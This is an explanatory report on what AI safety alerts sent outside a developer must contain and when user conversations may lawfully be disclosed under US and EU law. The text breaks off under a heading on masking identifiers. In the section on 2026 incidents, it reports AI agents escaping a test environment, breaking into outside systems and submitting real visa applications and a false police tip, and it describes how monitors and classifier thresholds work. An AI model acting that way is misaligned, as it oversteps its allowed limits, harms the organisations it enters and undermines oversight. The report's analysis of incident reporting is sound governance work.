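# Confidentiality, user privacy and hazardous content in AI safety alerts sent outside the developer

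## What an external AI safety alert is and what it must contain

An external alert is a warning about the behaviour or misuse of an AI system, sent to someone outside the organisation that built it. It may concern something the system did unasked, such as breaking into another company's computers during a test, or something a person tried to do with the system, such as getting help with a weapon. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to send such alerts in certain cases, and in October 2026 the White House demanded them from AI developers in general. The evidence behind an alert can include private conversations, company secrets and dangerous technical detail, so the sender has to decide how much of it to share and with whom.

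The sender may be a person or a machine. Developers run monitors, which are software or staff that watch a system's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flag what looks dangerous. Outsiders can also send alerts. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a state portal that takes confidential reports from the public and developers, and CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* noted that companies disclosed some 2026 incidents only after independent researchers had found them. The recipient is an outside body or person: a regulator, a security agency, a police force, or an organisation whose systems the AI has damaged.

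An alert has two parts, which can be sent separately. The notice is a short first message in which the sender tells the recipient that something has happened and how urgent it is. The evidence file contains the supporting transcripts, logs, scores and model outputs. A transcript is the record of an exchange between a model and a user or an agent (a model that carries out a task through software tools). It includes the tool calls and, if the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. The recipient uses the notice to begin triage, the first sorting of alerts by whether they are real, how serious they are and who should act. If the notice has too little detail, the recipient has to guess, but sending the full evidence file at this stage exposes personal information and secrets before anyone knows whether the alert is real.

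### How an alert differs from information sharing

AI companies also routinely share safety information with each other. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats against models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security.

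Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting by timing and direction. Sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, and companies do it to learn from each other. A report follows a particular event that meets a definition, and it normally goes one way, from a company to an authority. The Forum wants the two kept separate because companies will share less if doing so might trigger a legal duty. It told a May 2026 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the US standards agency) that its own sharing channel has no role in mandatory reporting.

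External alerts are a wider category than the Forum's incident reports. They include voluntary warnings and warnings to private organisations, such as a company whose servers an AI agent has entered. Like an incident report, an external alert concerns one event or pattern of events, and its sender expects the recipient to act on it.

### What makes the evidence sensitive

Transcripts can contain private information about users and other people. Users tell chatbots about their health, work and families, so an account that includes a question about a pathogen may also include one about a diagnosis. They also name colleagues and relatives who have never used the system and don't know that a record of them exists.

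Disclosing model internals affects the developer's interests. Model internals are information that reveals how the model or its monitor works, such as readings of the model's internal activity, the score a classifier (a program that rates how likely a text is to be dangerous) gave a conversation, or the threshold at which the classifier raises a flag. Some of this information is a trade secret, meaning it has commercial value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Some of it also matters for security, because an attacker who knows the threshold knows how far to tone down a request to avoid a flag.

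Hazardous detail in an alert puts the public at risk, though they have no part in the exchange between sender and recipient. If a model has written out a working method for causing mass harm, every copy of the transcript also contains that method. This is known as an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

A single line of text can fall into all of these categories. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards contains the user's own words, exposes a weakness in the developer's product, and may work for others who read it. Removing the user's name does not solve the last two problems.

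### What the rules ask for

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 22757.13, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a reporting mechanism with four fields: the date of the critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model. None of the fields requires a transcript, log or score. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but is not required to.

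New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) adopts the same four fields almost word for word. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) includes all four in the reporting mechanism but lists only three in the developer's own duty, leaving out internal use. In the terms defined above, all three states require a notice, and a paragraph or two would probably satisfy each of them.

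The EU asks for much more. Article 55(1)(c) of its AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable class, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European regulator for such models. The Act describes the required content only as "relevant information". A Code of Practice, which providers may follow to demonstrate compliance, specifies nine items, listed in the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission published a template with matching fields on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

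The third main text is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US administration's current term for AI. The practices centre on the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so an agent that obeys hostile text planted in a web page falls outside the definition.

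| Field | California, New York, Illinois | EU Code of Practice | US key practices (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Date of the incident | 1. Start and end dates, or best estimates | Timeline, for affected parties |
| Grounds for reporting | Reasons the incident qualifies | No separate item | Account of the unsanctioned actions |
| Events | Short and plain statement | 3. Chain of events | Transcripts, for affected parties' responders |
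| Internal use | Yes or no | No separate item | No separate item |
| Harm | No field | 2. Harm and victims | No separate item |
| Model | No field | 4. Model involved | No separate item |
| Evidence | No field | 5. Description of the available material | Transcripts, as above |
| Action | No field | 6. Provider's response; 7. advice to authorities | Lessons learned, for other firms in the supply chain |
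| Cause | No field | 8. Root cause, with outputs, inputs used and failed safeguards | Explanation of the unsanctioned actions |
| Patterns | No field | 9. Related patterns, including near misses | Near-misses, for NIST and the NSA |

Items 1 to 7 of the Code belong in the initial report. If the provider does not yet know something, it records the gap, and the level of detail should match the severity of the incident. Items 8 and 9 can wait for later reports. This order suits how investigations proceed and addresses the Forum's complaint that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when the analysis of causes is expected to be finished by then. The template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which act legal would have expected and a recipient doing triage would also want to know.

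Item 5 calls for a description of the evidence, so a provider can meet it by saying that it holds a transcript, without sending the transcript. Item 8 is the field in these laws and the Code most likely to expose sensitive material, because an account of "the inputs used" may be hard to write without repeating what a user typed or how a user got round a safeguard.

Only the voluntary practices specifically call for transcripts. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises the three reporting practices. Under the eighth, a developer notifies every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those the agent only passed through, and gives their responders timelines and transcripts. Under the ninth, the developer first meets its legal duties, then volunteers information on control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA, emphasising what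 the agent did without authorisation and why. Under the tenth, the public should get details where appropriate and "as early as feasible", in the words of The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The seven earlier practices largely determine what an evidence file can hold. To prepare, developers limit an agent's access to what its task needs, define severity scores, run drills and open a channel for outsiders to report problems. They then monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, and place decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds. After an incident, they preserve model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rejected tool calls and tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs, in enough detail to reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning. Humans verify the key facts, and models from a different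 family cross-check them. Before restarting, developers rebuild from known clean versions and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

National Law Review points out that a file this detailed may conflict with a company's own retention schedules and with the duty in privacy law to keep no more data than necessary. The federal list of fields is also unfinished. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST still plans to examine what technical evidence and context AI incident reports need.

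### When an alert is due

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 on the amendment's text | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
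| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovery | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
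| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or environment; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
| EU Code | Follow-up | Every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Same |
| White House demand, October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Government and affected parties |

Lawyers disagree about when incident reporting starts in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the safety framework and the audits as the parts delayed until 2028, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) puts incident reporting in 2028 as well. The Senate amendment supports the earlier date because it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets no later start for incident reports, but the signed act could differ. New York's start date is clear, and National Law Review's *New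 York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the state has already opened its portal.

The White House demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up on 4 October 2026. After Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents, the Force said that notifying the government and repairing the harm was a critical national security duty and not optional. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish broadcaster's report, adds that the statement said late reports would not be tolerated but named no penalty for them. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* also found no mechanism for checking compliance.

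It is hard to call this a legal duty, because as of September CNA had found no federal law that generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour. Existing federal rules apply only when an incident has some other consequence. For example, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that in mid-October the head of the Force, Jay Clayton, was still only considering mandatory reporting. The Force has until the start of February 2027 to make its recommendations, and by 12 November its members were discussing progress on national reporting standards.

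### The incidents of 2026 and the thresholds

The state deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which is narrowly defined. The Illinois definition has four branches, and the other two states use essentially the same ones. Two branches require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of model weights and the other from loss of control of a model. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

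*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no breakout of 2026 clearly met this definition. An OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, in an email to a general inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google took nearly two months to tell the public. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. None of these incidents killed or injured anyone. A lawyer might argue that an escape fits the part of the definition that covers deception, but would have to show both that the AI deceived its developer and that the risk of catastrophe increased.

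Anthropic's incidents were milder still. One model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Another sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the tip went out in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police were told in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which came before detection. A statutory deadline that runs from discovery or reasonable belief would not have started during that period, so better monitoring would reduce the delay in cases like this more than a shorter deadline would.

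Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required a report on the Hugging Face incident. Fischer and Presta doubt that it did, because the attack caused no death, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no serious harm to property or fundamental rights. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Code's five-day deadline for serious breaches is more consistent with their reading. OpenAI did report to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

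The Frontier Model Forum and GovAI, an AI governance think tank, disagree about where the threshold should lie. The Forum would leave near-misses and lesser events to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad definitions bury serious reports under trivial ones. According to Hoefer, GovAI recommends that reporting regimes cover near-misses. The Forum represents the companies that would have to do the reporting, but its concern about volume is a real one for the people who triage the reports. Still, if a threshold doesn't clearly cover the Medicare, Gemini and Hugging Face intrusions, the recipient has to rely on the developer's goodwill, which can mean delays like the month's wait in Australia. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its investigation first. An early notice, with the evidence file sent later, would have addressed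 that criticism.

### The example alert

The following case is invented. A developer's monitor flags a conversation of 40 turns in which a user seeks help with restricted biological work. The model answers some of the requests, and in one reply it writes out a laboratory protocol. The developer wants to warn a government body that deals with biological threats. Its evidence file contains:

- the transcript of all 40 turns, with 20 personal identifiers in it, among them the user's name, an employer and the names of two colleagues;
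- account data, including an email address, payment details and login records;
- a classifier score of 0.93, together with the threshold of 0.80 at which the monitor raises a flag;
- a reading from inside the model, which a detector trained on the model's internal activity produced;
- the protocol, whose contents stay undescribed here.

The developer could fill in most of California's form within minutes. It knows the date, it knows the conversation did not arise from internal use, and it could write the short and plain statement in one sentence. It would struggle to give the reasons the incident qualifies, because nobody has come to harm and the model deceived no one at the company. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, however alarming the conversation, because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents.

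The other rules fit no better. Under the EU Code, the conversation looks like a near miss, which a provider reports when it seems connected to a serious incident. The federal key practices concern agents that act without instructions, but here a user gave instructions. The White House demand may come closest, because the task force is interested in jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) as well as hacks, and this user may have used a jailbreak. On these facts, the developer would be sending the alert voluntarily and would need a basis in privacy law for sharing what the user wrote.

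## When a user's conversation may be disclosed

For users in the United States, the main legal obstacle to a voluntary alert is the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute that restricts what communications companies may reveal. For users in the European Union, it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A contract with a business customer can prohibit a disclosure that both laws would allow. The US Constitution may also stop officials from opening material that the developer was free to send.

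### The Stored Communications Act

The Act covers "electronic communication services", through which users send and receive messages, and "remote computing services", which store or process data for the public. According to Lawfare, Congress defined both broadly so that the law would outlast the technology of the time. A covered company may not knowingly disclose the contents of a communication to anyone unless an exception applies. Customer records, such as names, payment details and login times, get less protection. The company needs an exception to give them to a US government body but may give them to anyone else. A developer that warns a business about a user's attack on the business's servers could therefore share the user's login records but usually not the prompts. Summaries of the prompts are restricted too, because the Act defines contents as any information about the "substance,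 purport, or meaning" of a communication.

Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does, and that both the user's prompts and the model's replies are contents. For over 20 years courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though the website is only a computer. Federal agents seem to agree, since one cited the Act when applying for a warrant to search OpenAI's records in 2025, but Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, from Perkins Coie, describes a panel of lawyers who also thought that many chatbots probably fall into both of the Act's categories.

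There are two main arguments that the Act does not cover AI developers. In a 2005 case about the airline JetBlue, a federal court held that dealing with its own customers online does not make a company a provider of a communication service. On similar reasoning, an AI developer might be the "addressee" of a prompt, and the Act lets an addressee consent to disclosure. The second argument is that the Act protects content held by a remote computing service only if the company has no authority to use it for anything beyond storage and processing. In 2024 a California appeal court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they used their customers' content for their own purposes. The state's Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling. The same argument could apply to a developer that trains models on its users' chats.

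A narrow reading of the Act would give developers more freedom to send alerts but give users less protection. Until courts decide whether the Act applies, a cautious developer will assume that it does, because a user can sue over a knowing violation and recover at least $1,000.

### The emergency exceptions

Section 2702(b)(8) permits a company to disclose the contents of communications to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. Section 2702(c)(4) permits the same for customer records. Both cover only material that relates to the emergency, so one threatening message does not justify sending months of unrelated conversation.

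The test is easier to meet than it once was. Until Congress changed it in 2002, the test for contents required a company to "reasonably" believe in an "immediate" danger, according to the amendment history in GPO's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*. A company that is honestly mistaken about the danger can now meet the test. But the danger must be to a person's life or body, so a planned theft or a hack that threatens only property does not qualify, however large the loss.

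"Governmental entity" means a federal, state or local body in the United States. The definition excludes foreign police. That may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic sent warnings about users in Brazil and South Korea to the FBI, which passed them on.

These disclosures receive little oversight. Under the text in FindLaw's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2024), the Attorney General must tell Congress how many accounts the Justice Department received information on in this way, and summarise the grounds for disclosure in cases where the investigation closed without charges. The count includes disclosures to the FBI, which is part of the department, but not warnings sent straight to a city police force.

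Other exceptions can apply without an emergency. A company may disclose contents to protect its own rights or property, which could cover a threat to bomb its offices. It may give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, although a developer that built a monitor to find threats would have difficulty claiming it found one inadvertently. It may also disclose with the user's consent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* points out that Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to people "or to property". Anthropic's report on government requests uses the narrower test of death or serious injury. It is doubtful that a user who clicked through the policy has consented, in the Act's sense, to the wider kind of disclosure.

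### The GDPR

A transcript is personal data under the GDPR if someone could reasonably link it to a person. Article 6 lists six lawful bases for using personal data. A developer needs at least one of them to send a transcript to an authority, and three could realistically apply to an alert.

A legal obligation is the safest basis for disclosing a user's conversation. The AI Act creates one for serious incidents involving the most capable models. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act creates another for hosting services, which store information that their users supply. A hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned. It is unclear how far private chats with a model count as hosted information. Anthropic (2026) publishes reports under the Digital Services Act only for certain features of its Claude.ai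 service.

The second basis is protecting someone's vital interests, which in practice means their life or health. The GDPR's preamble reserves it for cases where no other basis plainly applies.

The third is legitimate interests, which the developer must weigh against the rights of the user. According to recital 50 of the preamble, reporting a possible crime or a threat to public security to the competent authority is such an interest. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* that a company like Meta cannot normally rely on legitimate interests to share data with the police for fighting crime, because that aim is unrelated to the company's business. The recital and the ruling are perhaps compatible, since the recital concerns individual cases and the court was considering data collection on a vast scale. An AI developer could also argue that preventing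 misuse of its own model is part of its business, but it would face less legal risk if a statute provided for the disclosure.

Even with a lawful basis, the developer may send only the parts of the transcript that are necessary for the purpose, under the principle of data minimisation in Article 5. Recipients with different jobs should therefore receive different files.

Health data needs a further exception under Article 9. The exception for saving lives applies only when the person the data describes cannot give consent, so it does not cover a user who is able to type threats. The exception for substantial public interest needs a basis in EU or national law. Unless a statute covers the case, a developer will usually have to remove a user's diagnosis from the file. Article 10 allows data about criminal convictions and offences to be used only under official control or where a law authorises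 it, and countries differ on whether a mere suspicion counts. This affects both the alert and any list of suspicious users that a developer keeps.

Sending data to an authority outside the EU requires an additional legal ground. Under Article 48, a foreign order is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, through which states request evidence from each other. A voluntary alert is still a transfer, even though no order requires it. The EU's data agreement with the United States covers certified companies but not police forces, so the developer would have to use the exceptions in Article 49. One covers important public interests that EU or national law recognises. Another permits occasional transfers about a few people for compelling reasons, provided the developer informs its data protection authority.

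OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) reflects this divide. Its Irish company, which serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, expects Irish authorities to bring a judicially authorised order and generally directs foreign authorities to government channels, except in emergencies. The French police are the simpler recipient for a warning about a user in France.

### Bystanders and business customers

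The two colleagues named in the example alert never agreed to any use of their data. The Stored Communications Act gives them little protection, because it covers communications and the people who take part in them, and the user's consent is enough to release a message about someone else. Under the GDPR, they have much the same rights as the user. The developer must be able to justify including each of them, and Article 14 normally requires it to inform people whose data it obtained from someone else, unless doing so would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. A developer can avoid most of these issues by removing the colleagues' names before it sends the file, unless one of them appears to be a target or an accomplice.

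Business accounts raise a different problem, because the developer often handles the data on the customer's behalf. This makes it a processor under the GDPR, which may act only on the customer's documented instructions unless EU or national law requires otherwise, so a voluntary alert could put it in breach. Confidentiality clauses commonly allow disclosures "required by law", but that doesn't cover a voluntary alert either. Some customers also buy zero retention, under which the developer deletes prompts and replies once it has delivered the answer. A monitor can still flag the text as it passes through, but there may be no transcript left to send. The developer can only solve these problems in advance, by writing into the contract that it may keep flagged conversations and report them in defined emergencies.

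### What officials may open

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but does not bind private companies. Under the private search doctrine, if a developer's employee reads a chat and hands it to the police, officers without a warrant may read the same text but may not search beyond what the employee read.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government needs a warrant to open files that a provider's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email to a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email unopened to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child abuse images, where an analyst opened the email and all four attachments. The federal appeals court in Denver held that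 NCMEC was a governmental body, or at least the government's agent, and that it had searched more than AOL had. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system matched all four attachments to known images, but no employee had looked at the files before an officer opened them. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the officer needed a warrant. Two other appeals courts had ruled the opposite way, reasoning that a match with a known file is so reliable that opening the file reveals nothing new.

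That reasoning is weaker for conversations. Most child-abuse reports rely on matching files with known images, which produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic filed in the first half of 2026. A threat or a request for a weapon is new text, so there is nothing to match it against, and a classifier's score shows only that it resembles dangerous text. If no employee has read the conversation, an officer who opens it learns a great deal that the company did not know. Human review before a referral therefore protects a later prosecution as well as the user, and it also affects how quickly a recipient can sort the reports it receives.

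The private search doctrine also does not apply if the company was working for the state. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated private railways' drug tests as government searches, even where the tests were optional, because federal rules had encouraged them. A law that required developers to scan every chat could lead to the same finding, and each scan might then need a warrant. Congress avoided this problem with child abuse material by requiring companies to report what they find while stating that they need not search for it. In October 2026, the White House pressed companies to report incidents. If officials also pressed them to search users' chats, defendants could argue that the pressure alone made the companies agents of the state.

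It is also uncertain whether the Constitution protects the privacy of users' chats. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Federal courts had apparently not ruled on chat histories by May 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). In June the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carried out a search when they obtained location data from Google. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) argues that the ruling casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information generally. But *Chatrie* concerned data that the police had demanded, and it does not stop a company from volunteering what its staff have read.

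Omitting the user's name from an alert may not keep the user anonymous for long. In the 2025 case involving OpenAI, the agents did not know who their suspect was, but they had two prompts the suspect had typed, one of them about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character. They obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account. An alert that quotes a distinctive prompt gives police the means to do the same.

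### Referrals in 2025 and 2026

The case that shaped current practice began in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. After staff reviewed the account, OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" required by its threshold for telling the police. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that the killer had used a second account.

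The province's account is less favourable. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that, according to the province's complaint, the reviewers had found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but OpenAI's leadership overruled them. British Columbia sued in California on 21 September 2026, after 37 other US lawsuits over the shooting. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the chat logs to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack but refused to give them to the province. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the emergency exception would have been hard to use by then, because the danger had passed and a Canadian province is not a governmental entity under the Act.

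OpenAI has since loosened its threshold for referral. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider the risk imminent, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the 2025 account if it were discovered today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police. Canada's AI minister said that OpenAI would re-examine older flagged cases under the new standard, but BetaKit could not get the company to confirm this (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

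OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. A smaller number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria and advice from mental health experts. The company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. A report on violence prevention, due in early 2027, may provide some of these details. Emergency requests from governments are much less frequent than these referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 for the first half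 of 2026.

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Lee County, Florida, who said she used Anthropic's Claude as a diary, wrote that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. The software flagged the entry, and Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that a human reviewer judged the threat credible and alerted the authorities. By 30 September she faced a felony charge. The Florida law applies to threats sent in a way that lets another person view them, so her lawyers could dispute whether a message to a chatbot qualifies.

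On 24 November a man in South Korea, angry at Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which alerted the Korean police, and on 2 December officers searched his flat. They found no explosives and decided he posed no danger, but were still considering charges, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026).

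The speed of disclosure also varies. In an August case in San Francisco, a user wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive in his sights. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026) reports that the company took four days to tell the police. That delay is awkward for a company relying on an exception for urgent disclosures, though it may have had other grounds to disclose, since the threat was against its own staff.

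The content of a disclosure can matter as much as the decision to disclose. In the Brazilian case, the authorities held a farmer for 54 days over an alleged plan to kill his son. His lawyer says that OpenAI supplied his prompts but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators could not tell whether he or ChatGPT had raised the subject. Minimisation should not remove parts of a conversation that might help the person under suspicion.

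### Should reporting be a duty?

In the cases above, the developer decided for itself whether to call the police. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* quotes British Columbia's lawsuit, which makes the case for a legal duty to call: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". OpenAI had already read the chats and linked them to a name, an email address and a rough location, so a referral would have reduced the user's privacy only a little further. A company also has commercial reasons to avoid publicity about its users' violence, and a legal duty would leave it less choice about whether to report. The counterargument is that nobody knows what the police would have done with a warning eight months before the attack, when OpenAI had seen no imminent plan.

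Privacy advocates worry more about everyone else's conversations. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that mandatory reporting would make companies monitor and disclose private chats on a scale that may conflict with Canada's Charter of Rights, and that it would take effect only once harm was close. The centre prefers duties to design safer products. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) proposes that companies instead disclose more about how they handle such cases. In *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Neilson expects heavy penalties and vague obligations to lead companies to keep, monitor and disclose more than they need to.

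ChatGPT's scale supports part of this worry. More than a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, uses it each week. A monitor that wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 each week would produce about 8,000 false alarms. Human reviewers can remove most of them, but a company that is fined for every missed threat and not for needless police visits has a reason to pass doubtful cases to the police.

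Supporters of a duty to disclose can answer that companies already scan conversations, so a duty that applied only when a reviewer had concluded that someone was in imminent danger would add no new surveillance. But such a rule would give companies a reason to monitor less, and in the United States, a rule requiring them to monitor would raise the question of whether they were acting as agents of the state. The wording of the threshold may also matter more than the duty itself. OpenAI's leaders decided that the Tumbler Ridge account did not show an imminent and credible risk. A law using those same words would have left the decision with them unless someone outside the company could check it.

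Canada has not decided whether companies should have to report imminent threats. The government put the question to an expert panel, according to The Logic, and in June 2026 it introduced Bill C-34, which would create a digital safety regulator with authority over chatbots (Torys, *Bill C-34*, 2026).

### The example alert

Suppose the user in the example lives in the United States and has a personal account, and the developer wants to warn the police. Disclosure depends on whether the reviewer honestly believes that lives are in danger and that the warning can't wait. A working protocol would probably be enough if the user has also described a target or bought materials. A student's request for the same protocol, apparently out of curiosity, would not be enough, so the developer should ban the account or investigate further before disclosing anything. The reviewer should write down the reasons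 at the time, because the developer may later have to prove its good faith.

| Material | Police, if the emergency test is met | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turns about the biological work, with the model's replies | General account of how the safeguards failed |
| User's name, email and login records | Yes, to find the user | No |
| Payment details | Only if the police cannot find the user without them | No |
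| Colleagues' names | Only if they seem to be at risk or involved | No |

If the reviewer read only 12 of the 40 turns, the developer should tell the police which 12. Under the *Wilson* ruling, officers would need a warrant to open the other 28.

A regulator wants to know why the model answered, and can usually find out without knowing who asked. The emergency exception extends to regulators, but a developer would struggle to argue that saving lives requires immediate disclosure to an office that cannot send anyone to the user. On a strict reading, even a summary of the model's reply counts as contents, so the notice should describe the failure in general terms, without the user's words or anything that could identify the user. A regulator that wants the transcript may need the user's consent or help from an agency that can obtain a warrant.

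If the user lives in the EU, the police in that member state are the natural first recipient, and the developer could rely on the Digital Services Act if its chat service counts as hosting. The legal obligation in the AI Act covers only serious incidents, and this conversation is at most a near miss, so to disclose it to the AI Office the developer would have to rely on legitimate interests and remove the identifiers from the file. It could first tell the Office that it holds a 40-turn transcript, and wait for the Office to request it.

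## Removing identities from transcripts

If the AI Office asks for the transcript in the example alert, the developer has to decide what to take out before sending it. The developer can mask the identifiers, replace them with pseudonyms, have a language model rewrite the text, or send a summary instead. These methods lower but don't remove the risk of re-identification, which means working out who a person is from a record without names. Language models have also made re-identification much easier.

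### Direct identifiers and combinations of details

A direct identifier, such as a full name, an email address or a passport number, identifies one person by itself. Other details identify someone only in combination. Thousands of people share any one ZIP code, sex or date of birth, but *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that the three together single out about 87% of the US population.

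Suppose the user in the example alert mentions a job studying plant viruses, a move to a new city in the spring, and a freezer failure that ruined a year of samples. Many people fit each description, but perhaps only one fits all three. A program that removes names and numbers would leave all three details in the transcript.

### Masking identifiers

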